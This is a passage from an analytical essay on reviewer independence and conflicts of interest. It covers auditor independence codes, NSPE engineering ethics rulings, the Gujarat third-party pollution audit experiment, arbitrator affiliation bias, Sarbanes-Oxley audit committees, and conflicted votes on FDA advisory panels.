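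AICPA applies its family rule to more people. When an accountant's close relative has a key position at the client, the firm loses its independence if the accountant is on the audit team, can influence the audit from outside the team, or is a partner in the office where the lead partner mainly practises. A partner in that office would not restore the firm's independence by leaving the team. AICPA seems to assume that partners in the same office can influence one another's audits without formally taking part. Canada's Commissioner wanted conflicted board members to leave the room for the same reason.

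### Ties that affect the whole firm

Under IESBA's code, no partner or employee of an audit firm may be a director or officer of a client that the firm audits. The ban also covers partners and employees of other firms in the same network. For example, if a tax partner in Leeds sits on the board of a company that her firm's London office audits, removing her from the audit team can't resolve the conflict because she was never on it. She must give up one of her positions, or the firm must give up the audit.

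The directors run the company and answer for its accounts, so the London auditors would be checking the work of a board that included a partner in their own firm. If they found a serious error, they might embarrass her and cost the firm money. Abstaining at board meetings would not change this, because she would still be a director and their colleague.

American rules have the same effect. The general standard in Rule 2-01 applies even where no specific ban does, and Zuckerman Law's *Violations of Auditor Independence Rules* lists acting as the client's management or employee among the circumstances that defeat independence under it. *ET Section 100*, a rule of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies, explicitly bars a firm from auditing a client if any of its partners or professional employees was a director of the client during the audit work or the period that the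 accounts cover. A partner who resigned from the client's board in March could therefore still prevent her firm from auditing that year's accounts.

These bans are broad. IESBA's version would stop a receptionist at an audit firm from joining the board of a small company that the firm audits, although she could hardly influence the audit. But outsiders can easily check compliance with a flat ban, as they can with clause II.4.e of the engineering Code.

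AICPA relaxed part of its rule with effect from 15 September 2026. Before then, a firm lost its independence if any partner or professional employee also worked for the client in any capacity, with a few exceptions. The new rule keeps the absolute ban for "covered members", broadly the people on or close to the audit, and for anyone else at the firm who has a key position at the client. For other jobs, the firm assesses the threat to its independence. If a junior tax accountant worked weekends in a client's shop, her firm could not have audited that client under the old rule, but now it probably could.

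Under the new rule, telling the client's board about the overlap is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, although it may count alongside others. City officials knew about the drainage chairman's tie to his firm, but that alone would not have been enough under this rule.

A firm can also lose its independence because of someone who has left. If the partner responsible for the audit of a listed company becomes a director there, IESBA treats the firm's independence as compromised until the company has issued accounts that cover at least twelve months and were audited without that partner's involvement. For a former head of the firm, the wait is twelve months. There is an exception for some mergers. The firm must also end any significant remaining connection with the person, such as a large unpaid debt. The SEC also has a "cooling off" rule for audit team members who go to work for the client.

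Removing an auditor from an audit is enough when the conflict can affect the audit only through that person's work on it. It is not enough when a partner sits on the client's board or a former boss now works for the client, because either gives all the auditors at the firm a reason to go easy on the client. The engineering Code's two clauses make a similar distinction.

### Honorary posts at charities

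The AICPA lets a partner or professional employee of an audit firm lend her name to a not-for-profit client as an honorary director or trustee, provided the position is clearly honorary and she holds it in name only. She can't vote or otherwise take part in the work of the board or management, and letterheads and public materials that name her must describe her as honorary.

An honorary trustee without a vote is acceptable, but a full director who always abstains is not, because she can still choose to vote. She could do so if the charity were about to lose an important decision by one vote. She can also read the board's papers, speak at its meetings and lobby her colleagues. Even if she recuses herself from every item, she shares responsibility for the accounts that her firm audits.

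An outsider can also check the honorary trustee's position more easily than the director's. The charity's by-laws show whether an honorary trustee has any powers, but checking on the director would mean reading the minutes of every meeting.

A position with real duties is a problem for an auditor even at a charity. PCAOB's *ET Section 191* describes an accountant who becomes a trustee of a charitable foundation that is the sole beneficiary of its dead founder's estate. Serving as trustee impairs the accountant's independence from both the foundation and the estate.

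The charitable purpose must matter somewhat, because the AICPA exception does not extend to businesses. The rule includes no explanation, but one possible reason is that a business would be using the auditor's name to attract customers or investors. Lacking a vote also doesn't remove every tie. An accountant who lends her name to a hospice probably cares about it, and she may not want her firm to report that its accounts are a mess. AICPA recognises that familiarity may be a threat but considers it acceptable if the conditions are met, which seems reasonable for someone who has no power to protect and is not on the audit team. The case for accepting it would be much weaker if she were leading the audit.

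AICPA also allows a partner to sit on a client's advisory board if the board's role really is advisory, if it neither makes management decisions nor appears to, and if it has few or no members in common with the board of directors. The partner can argue for anything there, which a recusal rule would forbid. This rule has the same weakness as the engineering Board's narrow reading of "decisions", because some companies do whatever their advisers recommend.

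IESBA's ban on serving as a client's director has no exception for honorary posts, but its exception for company secretaries follows the same reasoning. An auditor's colleague may serve as company secretary only if local law, professional rules or practice specifically permit it, management makes all the relevant decisions, and the duties are routine, such as preparing minutes.

### Dependence on one client's fees

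Fees tie the client to the whole firm, and IESBA deals with them mainly by limiting how much of a firm's income may come from one client. The limits are stricter for "public interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers.

Suppose a firm collects $20 million a year in total fees, and one listed company pays it $2.4 million for the audit and $1.1 million for other services. That client accounts for 17.5% of the firm's fees, which is above the 15% threshold for such a client. As soon as the firm crosses the threshold, it must tell those who govern the client, often through the board's audit committee.

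If fees from the client exceed 15% of the firm's total for a second consecutive year, the firm must consider, before it issues that year's opinion, whether a review by an outside accountant would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. If so, it must arrange one. After five consecutive years over 15%, the firm must stop being the auditor once it has issued the fifth opinion. It can stay longer only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each further audit before the firm issues its opinion. A shortage of other firms able to do the audit may be such a reason.

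The firm can also reduce its dependence on the client. If it gives up $600,000 of the other services, the client would pay $2.9 million out of $19.4 million, or just under 15%. Finding about $3.4 million of new work from other clients would have the same effect.

For a private company that is not a public interest entity, the threshold is 30%, or $6 million for this firm, and the code requires no specific action until the client's fees have exceeded it for five consecutive years. The firm must then consider an outside review of the fifth year's audit, and do the same every year that the fees stay above 30%. The code sets no date by which the firm must stop auditing the client, so a client could provide half of a small firm's income for twenty years if the firm concluded each time that a review was enough.

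The thresholds are easy to check, though somewhat arbitrary, since a firm that gets 14.9% of its income from a client is hardly more independent than one that gets 15.1%. If a public interest entity has provided over 15% of a firm's income for two years and does not disclose this, the firm must disclose it publicly.

Fee thresholds are also much less useful for large firms. A client that pays $10 million provides only 0.5% of the revenue of a firm with $2 billion in annual fees, far below any threshold. But if the partner in charge brings in $12.5 million a year, that client accounts for 80% of her fees, and losing it could ruin her career. IESBA acknowledges that it is a threat when one partner or office depends on a client. It suggests remedies, such as ensuring that the client's fees do not significantly influence the partner's pay, but sets no percentage threshold for this kind of dependence.

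### The client still pays

The most obvious objection to all these rules, and an old one, is that the company under audit still pays the auditor. Cook (1950) recalls a hearing at which an accountant, General Carter, told Senator Barkley that public accountants audited the companies' own controllers. Carter answered "Our conscience" when Barkley then asked him, "Who audits you?"

IESBA no longer relies on conscience alone. It acknowledges in its code that when a client negotiates and pays the fee, this creates a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat. It defends the practice as "generally recognized and accepted by intended users of financial statements" and says firms can keep the threat at an acceptable level. Besides the limits on dependence, the code forbids audit fees that depend on the result. IESBA also expects firms to collect their fees before they issue the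 report, so that a client can't withhold payment until it sees the opinion.

Investors' acceptance of audits that the company paid for is a weak argument for the arrangement, because they may accept them only for lack of any other audited accounts. The ban on result-based fees is valuable but incomplete, because a client that dislikes this year's opinion can choose another firm next year. The auditor may care more about losing several years of fees than about earning a bonus.

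A better defence is that IESBA's rules bind accountants, who can't make anyone else pay for an audit. If every firm refused to let clients pay, there would be no audits until governments or stock exchanges found another source of money. The code does list factors that could reduce the threat, including how far those who govern the client are involved in appointing the auditor and whether an independent third party, such as a regulator, sets the fee.

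## How choosing and paying a reviewer affects its findings

Accountants can't make anyone except the client pay for an audit, but a government that sets up a new kind of review can decide who hires the reviewers and where the money comes from. Around 2001, one American county wanted faster building permits, so it let property owners hire private engineers and architects to do the plan reviews and inspections that its building department normally did.

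### Two rulings on who hires the reviewer

In Case 01-7, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered whether engineers could ethically do private plan reviews and inspections under a county ordinance. The ordinance required a reviewer to have a licence, not to have designed the building, and to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance for residential projects or $2 million for commercial ones. The county would also re-audit 20% of the privately certified plans and 50% of the private inspections. Critics still objected that owners would select and pay the people who judged their plans.

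The Board shared this concern and asked how an engineer could serve the public interest, or even appear to, while taking money from the private party who wanted the approval. But it would not call the work unethical if the engineer fully disclosed the arrangement. The county had adopted the programme by law, and careless reviewers would have to worry about the re-audits, the licensing board and their insurance premiums. The Board added that the county could reduce the conflict by hiring and paying the reviewers itself, with fees collected from property developers.

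Disclosure alone probably would not have been enough. In Case 94-1, an engineer had done site studies for a property developer, and the state's transport department later chose him to oversee preliminary design of a wider highway and a new interchange that would serve the same development. He told the department about his earlier work, but NSPE's Board still held that he should not have accepted the state's contract, because the two jobs were too closely connected. The county's reviewers were at least as close to the owners who paid them, so the ruling in their favour depends heavily on the other safeguards, especially the re-audits.

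Case 21-5, about twenty years later, was stricter. An agency had funded a construction project on the condition that the design receive an independent peer review. Contractor W led the team that would design and build the project. Engineer D, who prepared the design, directly hired Engineer F to review it. NSPE's Board held that the review was not independent, because Engineer F might have to disagree with Engineer D and might not get paid if the review led to major changes.

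The Board said the project's owner should hire and pay the reviewer. But it accepted that the leader of a design-build team could hire both engineers if they came from different firms, and it concluded that Contractor W should have hired Engineer F.

The Board did not explain why it was acceptable for the contractor to hire Engineer F. One good reason is that Engineer F would no longer depend on the engineer whose work was under review. The contractor would also probably have to answer to the owner for a defective design, so it would want to hear about errors before building started. However, the contractor led the team that produced the design. If it had agreed to a fixed price and Engineer F found that the foundations needed another $2 million of concrete, the contractor would have even more reason than Engineer D to wish that the reviewer had kept quiet. Having the contractor hire the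 reviewer is an improvement, but it would have been better for the owner to do so.

Having the property owner pay the reviewer was the problem in Case 01-7 but the preferred solution in Case 21-5. The rulings are consistent if whoever would lose most from a wrongly favourable report should hire the reviewer. In Case 21-5 that was the owner, who would be left with a defective structure. In Case 01-7 the owners wanted permits, and much of the danger from a bad plan would fall on later buyers, tenants and neighbours, so the county was better placed to hire a reviewer on their behalf.

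### What an adverse report costs the reviewer

Some fee arrangements reward a particular finding directly. In Case 91-2, a client asked an engineer to look for errors in another engineer's design for a wastewater plant. The reviewer's fee would depend on what the client won from the first engineer in court or in a settlement, so finding no errors would mean earning nothing. NSPE's Board held that accepting these terms was unethical. It also quoted an earlier opinion that engineers must give impartial judgements without regard to their "future retention".

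A flat fee avoids the first problem but, as with financial auditors, the reviewer may still lose the next contract.

The size of that incentive is easy to estimate in principle. Suppose a reviewer has found a serious fault and can either report it or write a lenient report that leaves it out. *L* is the chance that the client renews the contract after a lenient report, and *A* is the chance that it does so after an adverse one. *V* is the value of the future work to the reviewer. *d* is the chance that someone detects a false report, and *P* is the penalty the reviewer would then suffer. Leniency pays if

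(*L* − *A*) × *V* > *d* × *P*

The left side is what the reviewer expects to lose by reporting the fault, and the right side is what it expects to lose by hiding it. Suppose the chance of renewal is 0.9 after a clean report and 0.5 after an adverse one, and the future work is worth $3 million. An adverse report then costs the reviewer 0.4 × $3 million, or $1.2 million. If the chance of detection is 0.1 and the penalty is $5 million, a false report costs 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000. The reviewer would be $700,000 better off, on average, hiding the fault.

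All of these figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of possible remedies:

| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting the fault | Expected loss from hiding it | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the reviewer | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Lenient |
| Same, but a conflicted director abstains | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Lenient |
| Same, with a 20% chance of detection | $1.2 million | $1 million | Lenient |
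| Same, with a 50% chance of detection | $1.2 million | $2.5 million | Adverse |
| Third party assigns reviewers regardless of findings | $0 | $0.5 million | Adverse |

The director in the second row works for the reviewer, also has a post with the client, and abstains when the reviewer's board votes on whether to approve the report. His abstention changes none of the five terms. The client still decides on renewal, the future work is worth just as much, and a false report is no easier to detect and no more costly. His voting colleagues know that an adverse report would cost the firm $1.2 million. Full recusal would stop him from arguing for leniency, but the firm would still have the same financial reason to be lenient.

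The third and fourth rows use the re-audit rates from Case 01-7 as the chance of detection, which generously assumes that a re-audit always finds the fault. With these figures, honesty would be more profitable if the chance of detection were above 24%, so re-auditing half of the inspections would be enough, but re-auditing a fifth of the plans would not. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to rise to $12 million to have the same effect, which might be more than a small firm could pay.

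Assignment by a third party changes the other side of the formula. If the third party ignores earlier findings, for example by drawing lots, a reviewer is as likely to get the next job after an adverse report as after a lenient one. *L* minus *A* is then zero, so even a small expected penalty makes the adverse report more profitable. Limits on the share of a firm's income that may come from one client, like those in the accountants' code, only keep *V* small relative to the firm.

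The formula leaves out conscience, and plenty of reviewers would report the fault and accept the loss. It also leaves out bribes and the cost of doing the work. If proper testing costs $600,000 more than inventing the results, a reviewer that faces an expected penalty of $500,000 would still come out $100,000 ahead by inventing them, even if a third party assigned it at random. Someone has to pay reviewers enough to do the tests and then check that they did.

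### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a combination of these remedies with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

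This system already had rules to protect auditors' independence. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a price had paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

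The three-year limit failed because an audit firm sells its services to many plants. If it is known for leniency, it can replace a client it has to give up with another that wants the same treatment. The value of future work in the formula therefore includes work from clients who know the firm only by reputation. Limiting an appointee to a single term might be a complete solution for a member of a public panel who has no other business with the appointing party.

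The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

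In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

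| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, while the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The clustering is also suspicious because an auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that passes without looking remarkable. If plants had really been keeping their emissions just below the limit, the re-checks would have shown a similar cluster.

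Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen or paid them. This means that the new system attracting more honest auditors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A comparison of these firms' readings with the re-checks, in a much smaller sample, showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence on individual firms is therefore somewhat weaker than the overall result. It still counts against the idea that the solution is to find auditors of good character, because the same firm could be fairly accurate at one plant and much less accurate at another.

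A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made the overall reduction look larger. Capping the highest readings lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to believe that the extreme readings were real, because the plants had long records of violations.

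The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports would probably have reduced emissions much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

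### What the experiment could not separate

The researchers in Gujarat introduced the new measures as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the re-checks or the bonus for accuracy each contributed to the 80% reduction or to the fall in emissions. It therefore does not prove that random assignment alone makes auditors honest.

The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system already reported more pollution than the others in the first year, before the bonus existed. Their reported readings then rose sharply at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else might have changed at the same time.

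The researchers also had theoretical reasons for combining the measures. If plants could still choose their auditors, re-checks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Central payment without random assignment would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fees would not cover the cost of the measurements. Higher pay without re-checks would let them keep the money and invent the readings. I find this reasoning convincing, and it fits the formula, but it is not evidence about the effect of each measure.

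A reviewer's independence does little good if the party under review can still control what the reviewer sees, and the package left plants some control over their audits. Plants under both systems knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance, so they could run their pollution-control equipment properly just for the day. Roughly three in ten filed no audit report in a given year.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system also cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they called these numbers "far from definitive". They warned that the effect might fade after two years if the people re-checking the audits began to collude with the auditors. They suggested assigning each reviewer for several years in fields such as financial auditing, where reviewers need a long time to understand a client. This would preserve the main benefit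 as long as the client had no say in the next assignment. Some proposals for auditing AI developers borrow both random assignment and central payment.

### Arbitrators who know who chose them

The formula describes a reviewer who calculates, but being chosen may also affect people who don't. Arbitration is a good place to look for this effect because in many international cases each side appoints one member of a three-person panel. The panel's members, called arbitrators, are private judges who settle disputes outside the courts.

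An arbitrator may favour the side that appointed her for two reasons. That side may have picked her because she already agreed with it (a selection effect), or being appointed may make her more sympathetic to it, even if she tries to be neutral (an affiliation effect). Researchers can't easily separate the two effects using records of past disputes, because the parties did not choose their arbitrators at random.

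Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to separate the effect of being appointed by one side from that of already agreeing with it. Practising arbitrators read about an invented dispute and decided how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. Some were told that one side had appointed them, while others had a "blind" appointment, in which arbitrators don't know who chose them. Because the arbitrators were assigned to these groups at random, prior agreement with one side could not explain a difference between the groups.

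Among 266 participants in the experiment, those appointed by a party were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear costs, according to *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a Wolters Kluwer post that preceded the published article. Arbitrators have a lot of discretion over costs, so the effect might be smaller on a question with a clearer legal answer. The experiment also tested individuals, whereas on a real panel two colleagues might restrain a biased arbitrator.

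No real party could reward or punish the participants for their answers, so every term in the formula was zero. The appointment still affected their decisions. They may have carried over habits from real cases in which future appointments were at stake. Whether or not they did, a promise not to reward an appointee would not have removed the bias. An abstention by someone at the appointing party would not have removed it either, since the arbitrator would still know who had chosen her.

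Blind appointments, in which arbitrators aren't told which party appointed them, are a possible remedy. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, a book chapter, favours them because they let the parties keep a role in forming the panel. The Wolters Kluwer post confusingly says that blinding can directly address only the selection effect, but then concludes, correctly, that it could reduce the affiliation effect. A party can still pick an arbitrator who shares its views. That arbitrator may also work out who appointed her once the arguments begin, as a reader, Florence Jaeger, commented under the post.

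Assignment by a third party deals with both effects, because neither side makes the choice. But it can't remove biases that are common among the people available. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard (2010), in *Attorneys as Arbitrators*, studied disputes between investors and brokerage firms. They found that arbitrators who also represented brokerage firms or brokers in other cases awarded investors significantly less than other arbitrators, but found no significant effect for those who represented investors or both sides. Unlike the experiment, the study could not show whether working for brokers changed the arbitrators' views or whether people with those views chose to work for brokers. Either way, random selection from a list full of brokers' lawyers would not give investors a neutral panel.

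In the experiments reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (2017), arbitrators generally performed at least as well as national judges had in earlier research. The article concludes that reformers should concentrate on structural safeguards and legal protections, whoever makes the decision. The Gujarat auditors' behaviour also supports this conclusion.

### Whether reputation is enough

People who defend letting clients choose their reviewers often reply that reputation keeps reviewers honest. If a reviewer approves everything, people will stop believing its reports, and clients will have little reason to pay for them. In the formula, a valuable reputation increases the penalty for a false report, because a reviewer that is caught loses other clients too.

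This reply has some support. Duflo and colleagues cite other research of their own that found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms. But under the old system, Gujarat's auditors still falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings. In the invented example, if the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the loss of reputation would have to cost the reviewer another $7 million for honesty to pay as well as leniency.

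Credit rating agencies are a harder test for the reply, since there are few of them and their business depends on investors' trust. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study was observational, and a wide gap doesn't prove which agency was right, but this pattern is what one would expect if reputation didn't offset the effect of the fees.

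A reviewer's reputation also matters both to the people who rely on its reports and to the clients who usually hire it. Those who rely on the reports want accuracy, but a client with something to hide wants leniency. Gujarat's regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, but the auditors still earned their income from the plants, which had to file an audit whether or not anyone believed it. A reviewer that wants to look tough can also report faults that don't matter.

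Reputation should work much better when the people who rely on a report choose who writes it and can find out whether earlier reports were accurate. The owner in Case 21-5 could refuse to rehire an engineer who had missed a serious fault, but might learn of the fault only when a wall cracked ten years later. Regular re-checks would give reviewers a record much sooner. In Gujarat, each auditor received an accuracy score based on re-checks after the first year, but the plants had no reason to pay for such scores on their own.

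## What happens when conflicted members leave the decision to others

A reviewer has less reason to please the party under review if someone else chooses the reviewer, but the people who choose may also have conflicts. A member of the selection committee might own shares in a bidder or have once worked for it. If members with such ties abstain, their colleagues decide, so whether abstaining removes the conflict of interest depends mostly on those colleagues.

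### Votes and quorums

Suppose a committee of five has to choose an auditor, and three members have ties to one of the candidates. If the three vote together, they can appoint that candidate however the other two vote. If one of the three abstains, the remaining two with ties hold half of the four votes. They can't appoint their candidate on their own, since 2–2 is not a majority, but they can block anyone else.

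The table shows what happens as more members with ties abstain, assuming that those members would all vote one way and the members without ties the other.

| Tied members who abstain | Votes left (tied–untied) | If a majority of votes cast is enough | If a majority of all five members is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–2 | Tied members decide | Tied members decide |
| One | 2–2 | Each side can block the other | Each side can block the other |
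| Two | 1–2 | Untied members decide | All three remaining voters must agree |
| Three | 0–2 | Untied members decide, if there is a quorum | No candidate can win |

Some committees require a majority of all their members, which here means three votes in favour however many people vote. An abstention then has the same effect as a "no". If two conflicted members abstain, the last one has a veto, and if all three abstain, the committee can't appoint anyone.

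Abstaining can suit a conflicted member. If the favoured candidate is already the auditor and the motion is to replace it, a member who wants to keep the auditor gets the same result by abstaining as by voting against, and she may also appear principled. An outsider should check what happens if the motion fails before treating an abstention as a concession.

When most of a committee's members have conflicts, their recusal can also leave it without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If the quorum is three and all three members with conflicts withdraw, only two are left and the committee can't act. Some rules count everyone in the room, whether or not they vote, so the three could preserve the quorum by staying and abstaining. But they would then be present for the discussion, which Canada's Commissioner objected to in the clean-technology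 case.

A committee could base its quorum and majority on the number of members without a conflict. But if three of five members abstained, two people would decide for the whole committee, and they might disagree. Substitutes with no tie to any candidate would be better, as long as the conflicted members don't choose them.

### Audit committees after Sarbanes-Oxley

American law keeps the managers of listed companies, who have the strongest conflict of interest, off the body that selects the auditor. Managers used to have a large say in hiring the firm that would check their accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to the audit committee, a group of board directors, in Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disputes with management over the accounts. Committee members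 may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and the company must provide whatever money the committee decides the audit needs.

This rule is much stronger than a promise by the chief executive to abstain, because he has no vote on the auditor to give up and the rule applies every year. However, the company still pays the auditor, and it also pays the directors on the committee.

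Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2015), in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence*, found that managers still influenced the choice of auditor after the Act, and that auditors chosen under this influence were less independent afterwards. An auditor who defers to managers is more likely to let doubtful figures through, which lowers the quality of the audit.

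Audit committee members are part-time directors who see the auditors mainly at meetings, while the finance staff may work with the auditors for weeks. If the committee wants to know which firm would do the best job, it will probably ask the finance director. He might answer honestly and still prefer a firm that has never caused him trouble.

The finding comes from company records rather than a randomized experiment, so other differences between companies may explain it. The companies where managers had the most say may also have had weak directors or messy accounts, and either could make an audit worse, whoever chose the auditor.

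*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) reports experiments with highly experienced auditors and with preparers, the people who draw up a company's accounts. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring of auditors. Surprisingly, the auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. Perhaps noticing the imbalance made them more suspicious. Challenging management is easier in an experiment, though, because no real client will drop the auditor the next year.

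Evidence on dismissals is more favourable to the reform. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors*, based on 2,393 observations from after the Act, reports that stronger audit committees demanded more assurance from auditors and were less likely to dismiss them. It also reports fewer dismissals following an unfavourable opinion. If so, an auditor who gives an honest but unwelcome opinion is now less likely to lose future work. That risk was the main incentive problem in the invented example of the lenient reviewer. However, a committee may also keep an auditor because everyone has become comfortable, so a low dismissal rate is not always a good sign.

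### How conflicted drug advisers voted

Audit committees choose auditors in private, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote in public on questions such as whether it should approve a drug. It reads out the members' declared conflicts at the start of the meeting, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without them. The panels only advise, and the FDA makes the final decision.

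*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers the records of 221 drug advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, most often consulting work or investments. Many of the conflicts were with competitors of the company whose drug was under review, but about a fifth were with the company itself. Members recused themselves in only 1% of their appearances.

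The voting analysis covered the 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. Lurie and colleagues took one question from each meeting, picking at random if several were equally important, and compared how often members with and without conflicts had voted for the drug.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with a tie only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from those who also had ties to its competitors.

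| Meetings | Member's tie | Likelihood of voting for the drug, compared with untied members |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 (not significant) |
| 2001–2004 | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20 (significant) |
| 2001–2004 | Either | Relative risk 1.10 (significant) |
| 1997–2011 | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 (significant) |
| 1997–2011 | Sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 (not significant) |
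| 1997–2011 | Sat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 (significant) |

A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with a tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Lurie and colleagues calculated this from individual votes, though at one point they describe it as a 10% greater likelihood that the *meeting* would favour the drug.

If members without ties split evenly on a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 60% of those with ties would vote for it, and one of 4.97 means about 83%. The researcher, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, gave similar figures at a conference covered by AJMC, a managed-care journal. She said that a tie to the sponsor raised support by about 10 percentage points overall. Among members who advised the sponsor or had a financial stake in it, support rose from 50% to 85%.

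The most puzzling result in the earlier study is that ties to a competitor went with more support for the drug, when one might expect members with such ties to protect the competitor. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. They could test ties to the sponsor at only 11 meetings, far too few to rule out a substantial effect. Pham-Kanter did find one in a larger sample, at least for members whose only tie was to the sponsor.

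### Whether leaving them out would have changed the result

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without those of everyone with a conflict. No meeting's result changed from favourable to unfavourable, or the reverse. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that recusals would have changed none of the results in 221 meetings, and that the agency's supporters saw the study as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working.

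That number is much too high. Most of the 221 meetings were not in the voting analysis, and the recount could change the margin only where somebody with a conflict had voted. The breakdown for conflicts of any kind adds up to 43 meetings. Without the conflicted votes, the margin was less favourable to the drug at 31 of them, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4.

The 31 meetings are weak evidence of bias. Suppose a panel votes 12–0 for a drug and three members have conflicts. Without them the vote is 9–0, so the margin falls by three even though everybody agreed. Lurie and colleagues included unanimous votes in this part of the analysis, and up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour.

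Conflicted votes did change the outcome of a 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Without them, the meeting would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. The study did not cover this meeting, which fell outside its period, and would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had not classed it as a meeting about a specific product.

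Conflicted members' votes rarely decide the outcome when a panel mostly agrees, but they can when the other members are nearly evenly split. A panel's advice is also most useful in these close cases, because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. An average over many lopsided votes is therefore a poor measure of how much protection recusal gives when it is needed.

### What voting records cannot show

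Removing a member's vote from the count shows what would have happened if the member had abstained, but not the effect of recusal, because the member had already taken part in the discussion. If a respected cardiologist with a consulting contract persuades four colleagues that a side effect is harmless, deleting her vote leaves theirs in place. Lurie and colleagues looked for such group effects by checking whether panels with more conflicts voted more favourably, and found no relationship. But drugs and panels differ in so many other ways that they could easily have missed a moderate one.

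The records also can't show that a tie caused a vote. Consulting contracts aren't assigned at random, unlike the appointments in the experiment with arbitrators, and a company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. This matters less for a decision about recusal, where the vote is predictable in either case, than for a proposal that the member give up the contract and keep voting. If she held her opinion before the company hired her, she will probably still hold it.

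The FDA also screens out some people before the meeting, which complicates the comparison because the studies measure bias only among those it allowed to vote. If it removes the worst cases, the remaining members' ties will look fairly harmless, but that would not mean screening is unnecessary.

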